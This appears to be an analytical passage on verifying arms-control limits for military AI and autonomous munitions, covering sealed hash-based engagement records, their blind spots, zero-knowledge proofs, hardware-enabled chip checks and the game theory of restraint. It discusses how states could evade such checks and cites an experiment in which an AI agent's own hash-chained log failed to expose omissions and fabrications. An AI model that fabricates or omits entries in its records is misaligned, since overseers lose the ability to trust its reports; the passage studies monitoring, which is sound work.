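Military AI systems are harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which independent experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method exists for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out what the internal parts of a model do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

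### The evidence each safeguard leaves

Setting limits in design produces specifications, test reports and code. Monitoring during operation produces logs of what the system sensed, recommended and did, and sometimes a recording of what the operator saw.

| Safeguard | Evidence it leaves | What the evidence can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area limit in software | Specification, code, test report | The inspected version blocks dives outside the square | Whether the munition flew with that version |
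| Recognition threshold | The setting, test images, test report | Error rates on those images | Error rates in the actual square |
| Physical interlock | The device itself | The warhead cannot arm until a condition holds | Whether the target was lawful |
| Automatic monitor | Log of readings, alarms and interventions | What the monitor detected, and when | Faults it missed |
| Human supervisor | Log of commands, recording of the screen | What she could see and what she ordered | Whether she understood it |

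Inspectors could examine evidence about a munition's design before anyone is hurt. That evidence covers every munition with the same software, but it goes out of date when the software is updated. Logs describe a particular attack, but they exist only afterwards. A military that replaces supervisors with built-in limits may therefore leave less for outsiders to check after a strike, even if the limits work better than the supervisors did. The military can avoid this by having unsupervised munitions record their software version, mission settings and sensor readings.

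### Sealed engagement records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, thought it virtually impossible to prove in advance that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They proposed that states should instead be able to prove, after each attack, that a person had ordered it. Their proposed treaty would ban autonomous attacks, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells.

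The scheme depends on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. With a 256-bit hash, a forger would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ altered versions of a video to find one with the same hash as the original, which is far more than any computer could try.

For a supervised attack, the scheme would work like this:

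1. The console records what the supervisor sees, her hands on the controls and the commands she gives. Codes identify her and the commander responsible, perhaps stored on physical keys without which the weapon will not operate.
2. When she orders the attack, the system saves the stretch of recording that led up to the order. The state keeps this file.
3. A "glass box" on the console stores the hash of the file and the time of the order. The name refers to the fact that its hardware and software are open for anyone to study.
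4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The order has to come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes are working and copy the hashes.
6. If someone later suspects that no person ordered an attack, the organisation asks the state for the file and computes its hash again. If the two hashes match, the file is the one that the state sealed at the time.

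A munition that explodes would destroy its own glass box, so in Altmann's 2024 version such a weapon sends its data to the control station before it strikes, and the station computes and stores both hashes. The organisation would wait months before asking for files, though probably not much more than a year. It could check attacks chosen at random or follow up suspicious signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

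Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. He may be right about the cost of the equipment, but he also says the scheme still needs development and testing, and that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat.

### What a matching hash cannot prove

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the state sealed it. The file could still have been false from the start, for example if the state fed the console a staged video.

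Who holds the hashes also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in business, notes that a log designed to reveal tampering still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. If inspectors collect hashes every three months, a state that can break into the glass box has up to three months to replace a hash. Altmann's option of frequent downloads over a secure channel would shorten that period.

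The larger problem is that the state may leave an attack out of its records altogether. If a supervisor approved every dive in a given month, the records would look the same as if one more munition had attacked without approval and the military had never recorded it. An auditor who has only those records therefore cannot confirm that every dive had approval. Zhao (2026) proves this for civilian software in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, and the proof also applies to weapons. A single proven exception is enough to show that the claim is false, but supporting it takes independent evidence that no attack is missing.

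Zhao cites an experiment with an AI agent's log in which each entry contained a hash of the previous entry. Checking the hashes exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28. *Hearsay* (2026) found that in each of the sixteen frameworks for running AI agents it examined, only the software running the agent wrote the record. A military that builds a planning agent on such a framework would have to add a second record itself.

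For the munitions, the second record could be a physical count. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. If twenty munitions left the depot, eight came back and the organisation has hashes for ten dives, two are unaccounted for. They may have crashed or attacked something without a record. The count cannot show which, but investigators would know to ask about those two.

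Random checks depend on the same kind of evidence. Suppose a state carries out 1,000 attacks, 20 of them without a human decision, and the organisation examines 50 files chosen at random. It has about a 65% chance of drawing at least one of the 20 if the state sealed a file for each of them, and no chance if the state sealed none of those files.

A record also cannot show what the supervisor understood. Zhao adds that an approval is good evidence only if it is tied to the particular action, so the sealed file would have to link the supervisor's order to one vehicle at one position. A record is more useful for showing that she had no real chance to judge. If she approved the dive one second after the picture appeared, investigators could tell this from the timing alone.

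### Secrecy, code and destroyed weapons

States resist showing outsiders how their weapons work. When the Geneva expert group finished its report in September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the requirement that weapons be traceable and explainable, but traceability helps outsiders only if someone gives them access to the records.

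The logs are also valuable to an enemy. Video from a munition reveals how good its camera is, and a list of wrongly flagged vehicles shows an enemy what to use as decoys. Altmann's delay protects the operation in which the attack took place, but it gives much less protection to a recognition model that stays in service for several years, because a decoy that worked against it once may work again.

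Zero-knowledge proofs can show that secret data obey a rule without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes using them to check declarations about warheads. It also addresses the worry that a rival's hash function contains a hidden weakness. Russia and the United States could each use their own function on the same file, and the combined seal would be secure if at least one of the functions was. For the munitions, such a proof could show that the supervisor's order came before the dive without revealing the video, but it could not show that the vehicle in the video was a launcher.

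Proofs about AI models still take a lot of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which verifying one output of a fairly small language model took 803 seconds of computing (over thirteen minutes). That delay would be acceptable for an inquiry held a year later but not for a munition in use. The proof would also show only that a particular model had produced the output, not that the output was right.

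*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a check built into hardware, using a security processor attached to an AI chip. The processor could block forbidden uses of the chip or give outsiders proof of how it is set up. States might use it to show each other that their drones need a human in the loop. Rival blocs that do not trust each other's chips could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two gave conflicting results.

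Aarne and Petrie call the use of chips to enforce arms-control promises quite speculative. They ask how engineers would turn such a promise into a rule a chip can check, and what would stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war began. They also think it would be hard for a chip even to detect that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. The swap is the most serious problem because it would remove the limit during war, when the limit matters.

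Every scheme that relies on records works less well when a munition loses its communications link. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists the ability to work without a constant link among the attractions of autonomous weapons. If jamming cuts the link before a munition attacks, the munition cannot send its last readings, and the explosion destroys the copy on board. Investigators would therefore have the least evidence about these attacks, which are also the least likely to have involved a person.

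### Checks that need less access

Outsiders can check some limits without seeing any code. Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. He accepts that it is too late, since about 40 countries have armed drones. Inspectors could still check smaller physical limits, such as battery life. A munition whose battery lasts ten minutes can fly no more than 30 km at 50 metres a second. This limits the area at risk but does not help the munition tell a bus from a military target.

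States could also publish how they review weapons while keeping the results secret. For example, a state could publish a rule that recognition software must complete 1,500 trials without a false alarm, including a set number in dust. An enemy would learn little from the rule, and outsiders could judge whether the standard was high enough, though not whether the military followed it. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS encourages states to exchange their practices on legal reviews, but the exchange is voluntary and the draft allows for national security and commercial secrets.

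Cold War arms control offers models for exchanging other information. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, now defunct, and a related document still in force, states exchanged photographs and basic measurements of their weapons. They also accepted inspections and observers at military exercises. Altmann suggests doing the same for uncrewed weapons. Before any treaty exists, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes of attack records and confirm on request that a published recording is genuine. But a right to inspect can go unused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no state has carried out a "challenge inspection" under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

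Legislatures and courts can examine secret material without publishing it. A parliamentary committee with cleared technical staff could pick ten strikes a year at random and watch the recordings. This would not require rival states to trust each other. Courts see only what the parties present, and American courts often dismiss claims about combat before anyone examines the evidence. Cases that go ahead can reveal a great deal, even about matters not in dispute. For example, much of what the public knows about the safeguards on Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over a different issue.

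A judge may also be unable to tell whether a log is reliable. Bolat and Saimova (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Emerging Technologies*, raise this concern about evidence from opaque systems and its effect on fair trials. A supervisor charged over a wrong strike should at least be able to have an independent expert test the system that produced the evidence against her. A hash of the log, lodged at the time, would also help her by showing whether the military had since altered the log.

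The public can check the results of an attack more easily than the safeguards behind it. Gubrud and Altmann point to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a project of campaign groups that serves as the unofficial verification system for two treaties. Someone who finds a landmine can often tell whether it is a banned type, though establishing who laid it and when takes more work. A similar group for autonomous weapons could count dead civilians but would have much more trouble identifying the safeguard that failed, because a crater looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike.

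### Restraint without verification

Many governments will not limit their weapons if they cannot check that their rivals do the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that policymakers may resist regulating only their own side for fear of losing an advantage. Altmann adds that even an honest state may secretly keep banned weapons if it suspects that others are doing so.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a state would lose. Suppose a state gains g from observing a limit if its rival also observes it, and loses l if the rival does not, compared in both cases with ignoring the limit. If p is the chance that the rival observes it, restraint pays when

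p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l).

If the possible loss is four times the gain, the state needs to be more than 80% sure that its rival will keep to the limit, but this falls to 20% if the loss is a quarter of the gain. For some weapons, the gain g is negative because a state does best by breaking the limit while its rival keeps to it. Restraint is then worthwhile only because of the risk of getting caught and punished, however much the state trusts its rival.

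Gubrud and Altmann observe that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no verification measures. Those weapons probably offered armies little they could not get in other ways. The Biological Weapons Convention also lacks formal verification, but states have violated it. Autonomous weapons that can hunt launchers or tanks offer a much larger military advantage than blinding lasers, so the bans on bullets and lasers are weak evidence that a ban on such autonomous weapons would hold.

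Better verification may not persuade a government that is unwilling for other reasons. Altmann recalls that doubts about verification were a major issue when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The National Academies then studied the technical questions for the government and published reports in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. States developing an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 could face the same objection.

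The law of armed conflict binds each state whatever its enemy does. This is the usual reply to the argument that a safeguard puts a state at a disadvantage if its enemy does not adopt it too, and it answers that argument for any safeguard a state needs in order to obey the law. Passengers on a bus, for example, do not lose their protection because the other side's munitions also hit buses. But the reply does not cover limits that go further than the law, such as a rule that a person must approve every attack.

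Some of those further limits put the user at no disadvantage. With only twenty munitions, a commander destroys more launchers on the strict recognition setting than on the loose one, and so has a reason to choose it even against an enemy who ignores every rule. Holding fire when the link fails does put the user at a disadvantage, because an enemy with a jammer can stop the whole attack while its own munitions keep attacking. A state therefore has good reason to want proof that its rival follows the same rule, but sealed records would provide very little, since a jammed munition cannot transmit a record of what it did.
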